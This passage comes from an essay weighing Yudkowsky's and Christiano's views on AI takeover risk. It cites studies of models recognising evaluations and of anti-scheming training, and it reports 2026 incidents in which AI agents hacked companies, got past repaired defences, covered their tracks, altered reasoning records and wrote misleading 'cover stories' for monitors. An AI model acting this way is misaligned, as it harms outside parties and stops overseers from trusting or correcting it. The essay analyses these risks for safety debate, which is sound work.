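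In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92. Today's models are much more capable, so the gap with humans may have closed.

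Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and tested it in more than 180 simulated situations. Training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real work.

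Evaluation awareness can make a clean result far less informative. If a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use and passes 300 tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its rate of misbehaviour. If it instead recognises 95% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 15 tests are evidence about real use, and the upper bound rises to about 18%. The testers would need 6,000 clean tests to bring the bound back to 1%, and they wouldn't know which ones the model had failed to recognise.

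A model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested can also help its developers, because the model then has to behave well in both tests and real work to avoid discovery. Testers can increase this uncertainty by using realistic tasks and disguising tests as ordinary work.

Yudkowsky replies that the most important situation can't be staged safely. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Similarly, a capable AI might recognise that a small test offers no real chance of taking control.

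### The warnings of 2026

The break-ins of 2026 gave developers real failures to study. They support Christiano's view in one respect, because the models misbehaved before they could prevent correction. OpenAI could still stop training, repair its defences and learn that it had been rewarding similar behaviour.

They also fit Yudkowsky's worry that a test can itself be dangerous. The models harmed outside companies before release, and in September another OpenAI agent got past the repaired defences. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the safety monitoring used on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, though he didn't say which. If so, companies could have prevented some of the harm with protections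 they already had.

Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable". A company can't learn much from a failure if the records of it are false or if the tools used to review them give wrong results.

In the book's story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus found this implausible. In November 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the hypothesis. By then AI companies were testing their models extensively, and Hugging Face had recognised that an autonomous AI agent was behind the July attack. People were more alert than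 in the story, although OpenAI still took more than a week to connect the attack with its own models.

Some people inside the companies doubt that this alertness is enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

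OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The report has enough sources to be reasonable evidence of serious concern, but they are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees disagree. Their fears also don't show that a released model would cause a catastrophe. In its reply, Anthropic identifies the weakness in one proposed solution, which is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would better protect the public from misuse, but the incidents of 2026 happened during internal work. Developers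 would also lose the practice that OpenAI's case for gradual release relies on.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. His warning is important because he was one of Yudkowsky's best-known critics. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The warning is consistent with his earlier reply, since developers can have useful chances to learn and still fail to take them. It also shows that someone can reject Yudkowsky's view of experiments and still consider the danger urgent.

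### When AI does the research

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay says people lose control of a system when it goes off course faster than they can correct it. AI that does AI research could affect both how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by *Book Review*, describe an "intelligence explosion" in which an AI helps build a smarter AI, which helps build one smarter still, until the process reaches physical limits. They don't know how capable the first AI would have to be. Gioino reports that a GovAI paper of September 2026 also warns that AI could soon speed up its own development. The paper's co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, so some people in the industry share the concern.

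Christiano expects the process to be gradual. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up safety research greatly. But some steps in safety work, such as human review or waiting to see how a fix performs in real use, may not speed up.

Suppose a warning appears when developers are 12 months of research away from an AI that could prevent correction. A full cycle of repair and retesting takes six months. AI can speed up three months of that work, but the other three always take the same time.

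| Speed of research | Time until the dangerous AI | Time for one cycle | Full cycles possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 12 months | 6 months | 2 |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 4.5 months | 1 |
| Four times as fast | 3 months | 3.75 months | 0 |

In this example, AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, yet the developers lose their chance to finish a repair because three months of the cycle are fixed. If every part of the cycle sped up, they could still complete two cycles at any speed. Research on more powerful AI also has slow steps, including large training runs and building data centres, which could preserve some of the developers' time.

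Developers can also gain time deliberately. They could limit how fast AI takes over its own development, or assign more of their computing power to safety research. They could build tests and train reviewers before a new model exists, so that less work remains when a warning comes. Better methods for inspecting a model's internals could reveal a dangerous plan before the model acts, so that developers could correct an error that would otherwise be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares want far more time than these measures would provide. They propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop all research that could lead to superintelligence.

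### Trying repairs on the next generation

Part of this dispute can be tested experimentally. A company can develop a repair on one generation of models, then test it unchanged on a stronger generation that is still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Repeated successes would support Christiano's view that knowledge carries over, while repeated failures would support Yudkowsky's view and give companies a good reason to stop before the next generation.

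Even a perfect record would leave considerable doubt. If a method carried over ten times in a row, the chance of failure at the next step could still be as high as 26%, assuming every step is alike. The step to an AI that could defeat humanity may well be different, because it would be the first time the model had a real opportunity to take control.

Evidence can also test parts of the other premises. Researchers can measure how well models hack computers or deceive their testers, and whether trained models pursue the intended goals in new situations. Companies' pauses and delays are evidence about whether they would hold back from building a superintelligence. But nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. The lack of such a disaster so far is weak evidence that it wouldn't, because nobody would be alive to record one.
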